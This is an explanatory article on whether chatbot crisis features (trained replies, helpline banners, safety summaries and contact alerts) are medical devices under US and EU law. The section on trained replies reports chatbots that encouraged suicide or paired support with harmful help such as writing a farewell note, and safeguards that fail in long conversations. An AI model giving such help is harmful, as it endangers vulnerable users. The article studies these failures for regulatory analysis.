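# Should crisis features in general AI chatbots be regulated as medical devices?

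## How crisis features in general chatbots work

General-purpose chatbots are AI assistants that companies sell for any task, from homework to computer code, and not for health care in particular. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Many people use them to talk about their troubles, and some of those people are thinking about suicide. Over the past few years the companies have therefore built crisis features, which detect signs of suicide or self-harm risk in a conversation or respond to them.

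Some of these features now resemble the work of a health service. ChatGPT can flag a conversation, pass it to a human reviewer and text a person the user has chosen, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. A start-up selling an app that did only this would soon have to ask whether it was a medical device. OpenAI introduced the function as a safety setting in ChatGPT, and no health regulator has reviewed it or its counterparts in rival products. The companies decide for themselves how sure they must be before they act and how much evidence they publish afterwards. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over users' deaths.

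In law, a medical device is a product with a medical purpose. US law counts an instrument, machine or similar article as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. An app that analyses a photograph of a mole for signs of cancer is SaMD, but the code that runs an infusion pump is not, because it is part of the pump.

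The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. It reviews many devices before sale and can act against makers who skip a required review. The European Union regulates devices under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied to new devices since 2021. The regulation's definition of a device expressly includes products meant to predict or monitor disease, and makers of devices above the lowest risk class need an independent body's approval before selling them.

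Both systems consider what a product is for, so the details of what each crisis feature does and how its maker describes it matter. Nearly all the crisis features that the large companies now offer fall into four types: trained replies, helpline banners, safety summaries and contact alerts.

### The trained reply

The oldest crisis feature is the trained reply, which is how a model has learned to answer a user in distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) dates the company's work on this to early 2023. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, ChatGPT should refuse any request for instructions, acknowledge the feeling and steer the person towards help. It should direct people in the United States to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and people in the United Kingdom to the Samaritans. The model generates these names with the rest of its text, rather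 than having a separate program insert them.

The training starts with what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the kinds of sensitive conversation and to good and bad answers in each. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the version of this process that OpenAI described in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies and others rated the models' replies. OpenAI then trained the model further towards the desired behaviour and measured the results again. Even the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

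Anthropic shapes Claude's replies through a system prompt and reinforcement learning. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Reinforcement learning rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. Anthropic determines what counts as appropriate using feedback from people and material it generates from its own idea of Claude's character.

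In this kind of crisis feature, the model responds on its own, using only the text of the conversation. No employee has to see the exchange, and no message goes to anyone else. If the reply is poor, the user may not get a better one.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations than in long ones. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to block replies that go against ChatGPT's training. Some harmful content got past them, usually because the classifier rated its severity too low. The company has since worked on its safeguards for long conversations, and it moves some sensitive chats to models it considers safer.

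As models improve, replies that combine support with harmful help have become a more visible failure. Fried and Mills describe a study in which Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that tests AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models encouraged suicide outright less often than older ones, but a single reply would often urge the user to seek support and also supply what the user had asked for, such as a farewell note. Such a reply would pass a check that only looked for a hotline number.

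Chatbots can also recognise a crisis but give an incomplete response. On *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 test conversations by clinicians and crisis counsellors, 25 leading models fully recognised the crisis but left out at least one step the clinicians had specified in 35.3% of such cases. Most of those replies still offered some route to help.

Regulators would find the trained reply hard to separate from the rest of the product because the same model responds to both suicidal users and people asking about cooking. A change made to improve one kind of answer may alter the other. The next function is much easier to separate.

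### The helpline banner

A helpline banner is a notice with crisis contacts that appears when a separate classifier flags a conversation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations as they happen for moments when further resources might help, including possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. The banner offers ways to call, text or chat with a trained person.

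The contacts depend on the user's location and come from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from this detection system and "not from Claude directly". Dismissing the banner hides it for about two hours, and the user's account is not affected whether or not they dismiss it. Anthropic does not send the conversation to any helpline, so a person who calls has to explain their situation from the beginning.

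The banner may also go beyond a phone number and offer a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. In about five minutes, the user writes down personal warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic describes safety planning as a widely recommended approach for people with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The tool belongs to Koko, and Claude shares nothing with it.

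*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a panel in Google's Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website, with one touch. The panel appears when Gemini detects a potential crisis related to suicide or self-harm, and the option to contact the crisis line remains for the rest of the conversation. A milder "Help is available" module appears when a user may need mental health information. ChatGPT shows crisis contacts in a similar notice.

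The classifier can err in both directions. A novelist writing about a suicidal character may well see Claude's banner. Anthropic accepts this because it would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable when a false alarm takes only a click to dismiss. A miss is more serious, although the model's trained reply may still mention a helpline, so the user would see no offer of help only if both systems failed. Even when the banner appears for someone who needs it, that person has to decide to make contact, and busy helplines can keep people waiting.

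### Safety summaries

Both functions described so far work only within the current conversation, so they can miss signs of risk spread across several chats. A user might write about despair on Monday, then start a new chat on Thursday and ask a question that would look like ordinary curiosity from anyone else.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes on earlier signs of risk that the system carries into later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and the system keeps it for a limited time that the announcement does not specify. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create summaries and how long the model should consider them.

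ChatGPT uses the note to answer more carefully because of something the user wrote days before. It may calm the conversation, withhold details that it would give another user, or suggest something safer. Nobody outside the system receives a message.

The summaries work much like a patient's chart, which carries a history of risk from one appointment to the next. But OpenAI keeps them apart from ChatGPT's general memory and uses them for threats to other people as well as for suicide and self-harm. Their use for threats to others looks more like security than health care, which will make it harder to name a single purpose for the function.

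Errors in these notes last longer than errors in a reply or a banner. If a note mistakes a short story for a confession, later answers may be needlessly guarded, and the user may not know why. In the company's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.93 for relevance, so some contain mistakes. The opposite error occurs when the system never wrote a note or has already discarded it, and the question on Thursday looks innocent again.

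### Contact alerts

A contact alert is a message sent to a parent, or to someone the user has named, after the system flags a conversation. It is the only one of the four functions that gives someone else information about the user's state of mind.

OpenAI launched alerts for parents first, in September 2025, for families in which a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Automated systems look for prompts that suggest serious self-harm concerns, and a small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find any, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text or push notification. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alerts are currently on by default once the accounts are linked. The parent learns that there may be a serious concern and gets links to support, but cannot read the chats.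 The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent.

Adults got their own version on 7 May 2026 with Trusted Contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes in detail. It runs in this order:

1. The user opens the settings and nominates one adult. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept; until they do, the feature is inactive.
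2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch first, with suggestions for how to begin.
4. Trained reviewers look at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a possible serious concern, the contact receives a brief message. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without any part of the conversation.

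Either the user or the trusted contact can end the arrangement. OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds a safeguard to the third step. Unless the user has received the notice, OpenAI does not send the conversation to human review or alert the contact. The page also describes the trigger as talk of suicide, whereas the launch announcement referred to self-harm. This trigger is narrower than the one for teenagers, whose parents still get alerts about serious self-harm concerns.

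Lawyers on either side of the medical device question could quote OpenAI's wording about Trusted Contact. OpenAI warns users not to treat the feature as an emergency or crisis service or rely on it in place of mental health care. But when giving its legal basis for handling personal data on the same help page, it cites its interest in "protecting the life, health, and safety" of users and others.

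Meta began a similar service for parents in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and a person reviews each flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The service was first offered to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend it worldwide by the end of the year.

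Google may also introduce parent alerts. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) found text in the code of Google's Android app that would tell a child that a parent will be alerted to chats about "hurting yourself". Google had not released the feature when they wrote on 6 November, and such code does not always lead to a product. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be 18 or over, so it does not have the same need for parent alerts.

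Calling the emergency services would be a larger step. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it was working out when it might do so, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. Meta has gone further and is building the ability to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers whose chats with Meta AI suggest an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in the year before it announced the plan for Meta AI. Users choose their own Trusted Contact, but Meta's referrals might bring first responders to an adult who has not chosen anyone to be contacted.

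A false alarm discloses something very private to another person, and the user cannot dismiss it like a banner. OpenAI and Meta both admit that they will sometimes alert a parent without real cause, and both prefer that to silence. The parent may respond with kindness or anger, and the company cannot control which. Human review should catch some of the classifier's mistakes, but not the crises it misses, because reviewers see only what it flags. Review also delays the alert, and the contact may be asleep when it arrives.

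Schenck and AssembleDebug wonder whether an on-screen notice about the alert might stop teenagers from mentioning their troubles at all. Adults might also hold back after reading that ChatGPT may soon contact a friend. But sending alerts without warning users would be a form of covert monitoring, and few people seem likely to enroll on those terms.

### How many people this concerns

The best public figure comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, in its post on sensitive conversations, the company estimated that in any one week about 0.15% of active users hold at least one conversation with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". In September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, the calculation is short:

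0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000 people a week.

This figure gives only an order of magnitude. The user count covers all of OpenAI's users. The percentage is a year older than that count, and people who joined in between may differ from earlier users. OpenAI called its estimate an initial analysis that might change materially as its methods improved.

The figure counts only explicit indicators in what people typed, so it leaves out anyone who has suicidal thoughts but never mentions them or only hints at them. It will also include some people who are in no danger. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a system which finds a useful share of rare cases must tolerate some false positives, much as a screening test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. No clinician examined the users behind the 0.15%, so the figure does not show how many had a mental illness or went on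 to harm themselves. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

Roughly 1.8 million people a week is about 10,700 an hour, far more than a small team of human reviewers could assess. The reviewers for Trusted Contact face only a fraction of that, because the feature does nothing for an adult who has not set it up.

It is unknown how many ChatGPT users have set up a Trusted Contact. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, a ChatGPT user, had never received any notice of the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of Trusted Contact during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first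 suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, but that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

A crisis is a poor moment to fill in a form and wait for a friend to accept an invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that Trusted Contact should ideally be offered to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose nonprofit runs peer support groups, had heard from group members that they wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. She said that people who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and that those who have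 never told anyone may ignore a chatbot's prompt to name a contact. If she is right, most people who set up Trusted Contact will already have someone they can tell.

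## Deciding whether a feature is a medical device in US law

In the United States, a company decides for itself whether its software is a medical device. It can ask the FDA for a view but does not have to, and the FDA can disagree once the product is on sale. For a crisis feature the decision takes five steps:

1. Isolate the function from the rest of the chatbot.
2. Work out its intended use, which is the purpose the law takes the maker to have for it, and compare that with the statutory definition of a device.
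3. See whether Congress has excluded that kind of software from the definition.
4. See whether the FDA's guidance on general wellness products covers it.
5. See whether the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against products like it.

A feature can be a device only if it meets the definition. The later steps can only remove it from regulation, so a feature that fits none of the exemptions may still fall outside device regulation because it never met the definition.

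### Isolate the function

If OpenAI added a medical device function to ChatGPT, the chatbot's other functions, such as writing poems and repairing spreadsheets, would not become medical devices. Section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medical products, stops the FDA from regulating a product's non-device functions as devices. The agency may still assess how those functions affect the safety and effectiveness of the device function. Its 2020 policy on multiple function device products defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions.

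A contact alert is easy to separate from the rest of the chatbot because it has its own settings and reviewers, and its output leaves the chat. The helpline banner depends on a separate classifier, which Anthropic could presumably switch off without changing Claude's replies. A safety summary is harder to separate because, although a different model writes it, it has an effect only through ChatGPT's later answers. The trained reply has no clear boundary, since answering a suicidal user well might count as a distinct purpose or might just be part of answering whatever people type.

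Assessing a crisis feature separately from the chatbot also changes how the evidence looks. OpenAI estimates that only a tiny share of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it can call crisis use incidental to ChatGPT as a whole. But a helpline banner appears because a classifier has flagged a possible crisis, and OpenAI notifies a trusted contact only for that reason, so it can't plausibly call crisis use incidental to Trusted Contact.

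### Find the intended use

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, and the FDA's briefing for its advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), reproduces the text. Most of the definition concerns products for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, a description that fits a text conversation poorly.

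The definition mentions "other conditions" as well as disease, but only for diagnosis. Suicide is a cause of death, and suicidal thinking can accompany depression, psychosis or no mental illness at all, so a company could argue that preventing a suicide is not preventing a disease. That argument is weaker for detection, because acute suicide risk is plausibly a condition and finding it in a particular person closely resembles diagnosis. The FDA took a broad view of diagnosis in its briefing, including any digital mental health device intended to contribute to the assessment, evaluation or monitoring of a patient. It accepted that patients and caregivers, as well as clinicians, might use the results. A crisis feature comes closer to the definition the more it assesses the user rather than offering help to anyone who might want it.

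Under the current text of 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), a product's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Their claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all be evidence of that intent. Several commenters wanted the FDA to consider only or mainly promotional claims, but the agency refused (Federal Register, 2021) because a maker could then escape review by leaving the claims out. It gave the example of a company that sizes a stent for one use but claims another. A name can also be evidence of intent; the FDA suggested that calling a device "CardioCalm" implies an effect on the heart.

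The three kinds of evidence don't all support the same conclusion about crisis features. The companies mostly make claims about safety and support, and they don't offer these features to diagnose or treat anyone. The circumstances of distribution also favour the companies, since the features come with a general chatbot, no doctor prescribes them, and an adult has to choose to set up Trusted Contact.

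The design of these features is less helpful to the companies. Their classifiers are built specifically to detect signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and clinicians advised OpenAI on its safety summaries. A company would build such features only to find people at risk or to keep its product from hurting them.

The companies will prefer the product-safety explanation, and FDA practice gives it some support. The agency said in the Federal Register that if a firm sends health care providers specific warnings to protect patients who receive a drug for an unapproved use, it would not treat those warnings as evidence that the firm intends the use. Similarly, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that FDA staff at a public meeting in November 2025 listed missed or delayed detection of a crisis among the hazards of digital mental health devices.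 In that setting, detection is a safeguard inside a product. A kettle is not considered a medical device just because it has a switch that prevents burns by cutting the power when it boils dry.

The comparison suits the trained reply, which mainly keeps the model from making a bad situation worse. It suits the Trusted Contact alert much less well, because the alert responds to a danger that may have nothing to do with ChatGPT, such as despair that began long before the person opened the app. And the FDA's point about warnings concerned medicines that already had an approved use.

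### Why a disclaimer is not enough

A disclaimer, such as OpenAI's warning that Trusted Contact is not a crisis service, does not decide whether a feature is a medical device under US law.

The Federal Register notice cites many cases in which a seller's stated purpose did not settle a product's intended use. A jury convicted the defendants in a case about a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts, although the labels said the products were not for human consumption. Another jury convicted a man who sold the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs "for research only", after the court told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended. In a 1992 case, the court found that surgeons' gloves were devices although the manufacturer denied any medical purpose. Its only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely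 for medical use, and the cornstarch stored with them was a type used only for medical gloves.

Unlike a false label on a packet of drugs, OpenAI's disclaimer is useful advice, because a message to a friend may arrive too late. It is also evidence against the claim that OpenAI intends the feature as treatment or an emergency service. But OpenAI does not deny in the disclaimer that the system is used to find people at risk of suicide, the part of the feature that most resembles diagnosis.

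### Why users' behaviour is not enough

What users do with a product does not prove what its maker intends. Under the 2021 amendment to 801.4, for example, the FDA will not conclude that a firm intends an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that doctors or other providers already use the device that way.

This almost certainly doesn't protect OpenAI, which knows that suicidal people use ChatGPT. The wording applies to use by health care providers of a device that the FDA has already approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that is exempt from premarket notification. ChatGPT is a consumer product with no authorised medical use. According to a footnote in the Federal Register, the FDA's position on mere knowledge protects a product only if its maker can already sell it lawfully for some medical purpose, which removes most of the remaining doubt.

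Even without this protection, a maker's knowledge of how people use its product does not by itself prove intent. Under 801.4, that knowledge may show the product's purpose, and the FDA weighs it with everything else. The cases the agency cites usually included a good deal of other evidence. In one, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, where the setting left little doubt about what buyers wanted. The purpose of a chatbot that people use for recipes, homework and relationship advice is much more ambiguous.

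OpenAI's knowledge therefore matters most when the company has also built a feature for the use in question. An estimate that many users are suicidal is weak evidence of the purpose of ChatGPT as a whole, but it is much better evidence of the purpose of Trusted Contact when combined with that feature's classifier, review team and message to a friend.

### The dispute over whether chatbots are already devices

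*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile (Petrie-Flom Center, May 2026), takes a stronger position on ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026 to explain test results and help people prepare for appointments, drawing on users' uploaded health records. OpenAI states that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile reply that people will use it to avoid paying to see a doctor about a lingering cough. They argue that if OpenAI has not built guardrails to stop this, the lack of guardrails is part of the design, and the design shows that OpenAI intends the product for diagnosis.

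The disclaimer doesn't settle what a chatbot is intended for, but inferring that intent from missing guardrails is much harder to justify. The FDA's examples of design that reveals intent are features a maker *added*, such as a stent coating known to change calcification in blood vessels. A missing restriction is consistent with many purposes, and if it were enough to show intent, a search engine that lets people look up a cough would also be a diagnostic device.

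Under this argument, a company whose chatbot has no suicide safeguards would show an intent to serve suicidal users, because nothing stops them from seeking help from it. If the company adds a classifier to protect them, it has built a function that looks for a medical condition. The company seems to end up with a device either way, so neither companies nor regulators can use the argument to tell devices from other products.

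Martin and Peile also misread the statute in a smaller way. They quote the definition as covering "prevention of disease or other condition", but in the Act "other conditions" applies only to diagnosis. The difference could matter a great deal for a feature meant to prevent suicide. They also suggest that one device function could bring the whole product under the FDA's authority, but section 520(o)(2) would keep the other functions unregulated.

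*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* five months earlier (December 2025), had taken the opposite side. It mainly defended wellness chatbots such as Ash and Wysa, which offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and supportive conversation. It argued that these products don't claim to treat any specific condition, and don't evaluate users or tailor medical interventions to them. It contrasted them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that their makers market as treatments and the FDA regulates.

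This argument relies heavily on claims about the product, but the FDA rejected a test based only on such claims in 2021. Reason also praises Therabot, a research chatbot, for cutting depressive symptoms by 51%, which weakens its argument that such products provide no treatment. Its complaint about cost, starting with a registration fee of $11,423 a year, bears on whether the FDA should regulate chatbots, not on whether they are devices.

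The factual premise is false for some crisis features. A contact alert evaluates the user, first by classifier and then by human review, and triggers an intervention for that person. Reason cites the distress safeguards in ChatGPT and Claude as evidence that companies can manage the risks without device rules. It doesn't address the possibility that those safeguards might include the chatbots' most device-like functions.

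### Check the exclusions in section 520(o)

Congress removed several kinds of software from the device definition in December 2016. Two of the exclusions, in section 520(o) of the Act, look relevant to crisis features.

One exclusion covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention or treatment of "a disease or condition". The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that the law itself excludes this software, whereas physical wellness products depend on the FDA choosing not to enforce its device rules. A step counter qualifies for the exclusion, but a feature that looks for suicide risk does not, because preventing suicide goes beyond encouraging a healthy lifestyle.

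In the section 520(o) exclusion, the word "condition" applies to prevention as well as diagnosis, whereas in the definition of a device it applies only to diagnosis. A feature that only prevents suicide could therefore fail to qualify for the exclusion without being a device. The FDA accepts that some software is outside the definition even though section 520(o) does not specifically exclude it.

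The other exclusion covers clinical decision support, software that helps a health care professional decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat a patient's illness. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on both this exclusion and wellness products on 6 January 2026. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, saw the two revisions as reassuring for digital health companies. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), warned that the FDA is more likely to treat software as a device if it is a "black box" to the professionals who use it.

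The reassurance about decision support doesn't apply to crisis features. The user in distress is not a health care professional, and the friend or parent who gets an alert usually isn't one either. Even if every OpenAI reviewer were a psychiatrist, the alert would still go to a layperson, who sees none of the conversation and so can't check the basis for the alert.

The statute's exclusion for electronic patient records doesn't cover a safety summary, even though the summary resembles a patient's chart. The exclusion applies to records that health care professionals, or people they supervise, have created, stored, transferred or reviewed, but a safety summary is written by one AI model and read by another.

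### Check the general wellness guidance

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency treats low-risk products for healthy living. It covers a product if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. The guidance is not binding, but companies whose products it covers can expect the FDA not to enforce medical device rules against them.

The permitted purposes are weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function. A maker may also mention a chronic disease if it is well accepted that healthy habits help with it. For example, the maker of an app that tracks sleep and exercise may claim that tracking them can help someone live well with anxiety, but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

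ChatGPT's advice to a student who is stressed about an exam fits easily within the exclusion for general wellness software, but its response to someone planning suicide does not, even if the response is described as encouraging healthy habits.

The FDA gives the example of a program that records what a person eats and alerts the user, a health care provider or a family member to an unhealthy diet, and says this is not a device function. So a contact alert does not make software a device just because it tells a family member about someone's health. The classification depends on the subject of the alert, and possible suicide is a very different subject from weight management.

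The 2026 revision followed the FDA's dispute with the wristband maker WHOOP over blood pressure readings. It also sets rules for notifications. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health care professional could help, but it must not name a disease, call the result abnormal, set clinical thresholds or provide ongoing alerts to manage a condition. Prompts that recommend "specific clinical action" also disqualify a product.

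Google's mild "Help is available" module could probably meet these conditions. A banner that urges a user to call a suicide line is a less clear case, because it is unclear whether a crisis call counts as clinical action. The conditions also appear in a passage about products that measure the body, such as pulse sensors, and the FDA doesn't explain how to apply them to a conversation. Covington warned in general terms that ambiguities in the revision may be hard to work with.

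A product fails the low-risk test if it is invasive, is implanted or uses technology that could be unsafe without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. Software passes on a literal reading. But the FDA also advises companies to consider whether the agency already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate digital therapies for psychiatric disorders. A company would be unwise to rely on this guidance for any feature that responds to suicide risk.

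### Check the enforcement-discretion examples

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to apply device rules to a product that may legally be a device. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) focuses oversight on software functions that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended, and lists many others to which the agency does not plan to apply those rules.

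Some of the examples that the FDA gives are close to crisis features:

- an app that lets a user start a pre-specified nurse call or emergency call;
- an app that lets a patient or caregiver create and send an alert to first responders;
- a questionnaire on signs and symptoms that recommends a type of health care facility;
- a checklist of common symptoms that suggests possible conditions and when to consult a professional.

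The FDA's examples suggest that it would not regulate the helpline banner as a device. Gemini's panel lets the user call a crisis line with one touch, much like the emergency-call app. In the same guidance, the FDA classes apps that only list emergency hotlines as software that is not a device. Only the classifier that decides who sees the banner remains in doubt, because none of the examples involves a program that reads private conversations to find people at risk.

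Contact alerts resemble the FDA's examples, but in those a patient or caregiver creates and sends the alert. With Trusted Contact, the user agrees to the arrangement in advance, perhaps months before, and OpenAI decides whether and when to send the message. Meta's plan for Meta AI would alert emergency services, as in the FDA's examples, but the company would again start the process. A mistaken alert in the FDA's examples is the sender's own mistake, whereas here it comes from the product and its reviewers. The agency would probably think that difference matters.

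The FDA's November 2025 briefing adds two examples from mental health. One program offers a "skill of the day" that people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition can use when their anxiety rises. Another sends education, reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. A ChatGPT reply that suggests a way to cope with panic is similar to both. But the FDA called these programs low-risk, and that label would be hard to apply to a conversation with someone in immediate danger. The FDA can also withdraw its enforcement discretion by revising its policy, whereas it cannot withdraw an exclusion written by Congress.

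### What the FDA's November 2025 meeting settled

The briefing was for the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. For the meeting, the FDA defined these devices as those meant to diagnose, treat or prevent psychiatric conditions, and it included uses that "increase a patient's access to mental health professionals". The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) repeats the point.

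The phrase about access comes after the word "including", so the most natural reading is that it covers only products that aim to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, not every helpline banner. Many people who answer crisis lines are also trained volunteers, not mental health professionals. The FDA states at the front of the briefing that it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. A lawyer could cite the phrase as a sign of how the agency thinks, but it wouldn't be enough to win a case.

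The committee's chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, further weakened the link to ChatGPT by saying at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The committee's advice concerned products for diagnosing or treating depression and similar conditions. Her remark set the agenda for one day and was not a ruling that general-purpose chatbots are outside device law, although companies may be tempted to quote it as one.

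Members of the public raised the subject anyway. Two researchers, Agnew of Carnegie Mellon and Ong of the University of Texas at Austin, described widespread and unregulated use of general-purpose models for mental health support and asked the FDA to act against chatbots that pose as therapists. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, objected to the distinction between wellness tools and devices because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. That is a fair criticism of a test based on the maker's purpose, which stays the same even if the danger to the user changes during a conversation.

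The FDA (2026) has since published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper drew hundreds of comments. However, neither the paper nor the comments can change the statutory definition.

### A verdict on each function

The contact alert is the hardest feature to classify. For it to be a device, acute suicide risk has to count as a condition, and flagging that risk in a known person has to count as contributing to diagnosis. Both are reasonable readings, and the FDA's broad description of diagnostics supports them. However, the alert names no illness, a human makes the final decision, and the friend who receives it is only asked to check in. A court might compare the company to a teacher or landlord passing on a worry, though the comparison is less convincing because systematic screening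 precedes the alert.

The purpose of safety summaries is hard to classify, but they seem more like part of how ChatGPT avoids giving a dangerous answer than a way to monitor patients. They do follow a person's risk over time, as patient monitoring does. However, nobody uses them to assess or treat the user, and OpenAI also writes them about threats to other people.

These verdicts concern the features as the companies now describe them. "Low" confidence means that a well-informed lawyer could easily reach the opposite view.

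| Function | Verdict under present US law | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | Probably not a device. It is hard to separate from the general model, and its main purpose is to make the chatbot's own answers safe. | Moderate to high | Claims that the model treats depression or assesses suicide risk |
| Helpline banner | Probably not a device. If the classifier makes it one, the FDA would probably not enforce the rules. | Moderate on status; high on enforcement | Showing the user a risk score, or claiming clinical accuracy |
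| Safety summary | Probably not a device, because it only guides the chatbot's later answers. | Low to moderate | Giving the summary to a clinician, parent or user as a record of risk |
| Contact alert | Slightly more likely a device than not. No published enforcement-discretion example clearly covers it. | Low | An FDA statement on automated alerts, or a redesign in which the user sends the message |

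## Deciding the same question in the EU and the UK

A crisis feature can fall outside the US definition of a device and still be a medical device in Europe, where predicting or monitoring disease also counts as a medical purpose. But evidence of a product's purpose comes mainly from what its manufacturer has published about it. Great Britain's rules are based on an older EU law, and its regulator has stated its position on general-purpose language models.

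### The EU definition

Under Article 2(1) of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a listed medical purpose. These purposes include the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". Others concern injury and disability, or the investigation of a "physiological or pathological process or state".

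The regulation's list of medical purposes does not mention suicide, and it mentions prevention only for disease, so a company could argue, as in the United States, that preventing a suicide is not preventing a disease. A regulator would probably answer that a suicidal crisis is a pathological state, and that a classifier investigates that state by searching for signs of it in what someone writes. That argument is much weaker for a feature that only shows a list of phone numbers.

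Article 2(12) defines "intended purpose", the EU's term for intended use, as the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, or in the clinical evaluation. For a chatbot, launch posts and help pages are the obvious places to look. The FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, neither of which is on the EU list.

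The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), written by national regulators, explains how to apply these definitions but is not legally binding. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised version in June 2025.

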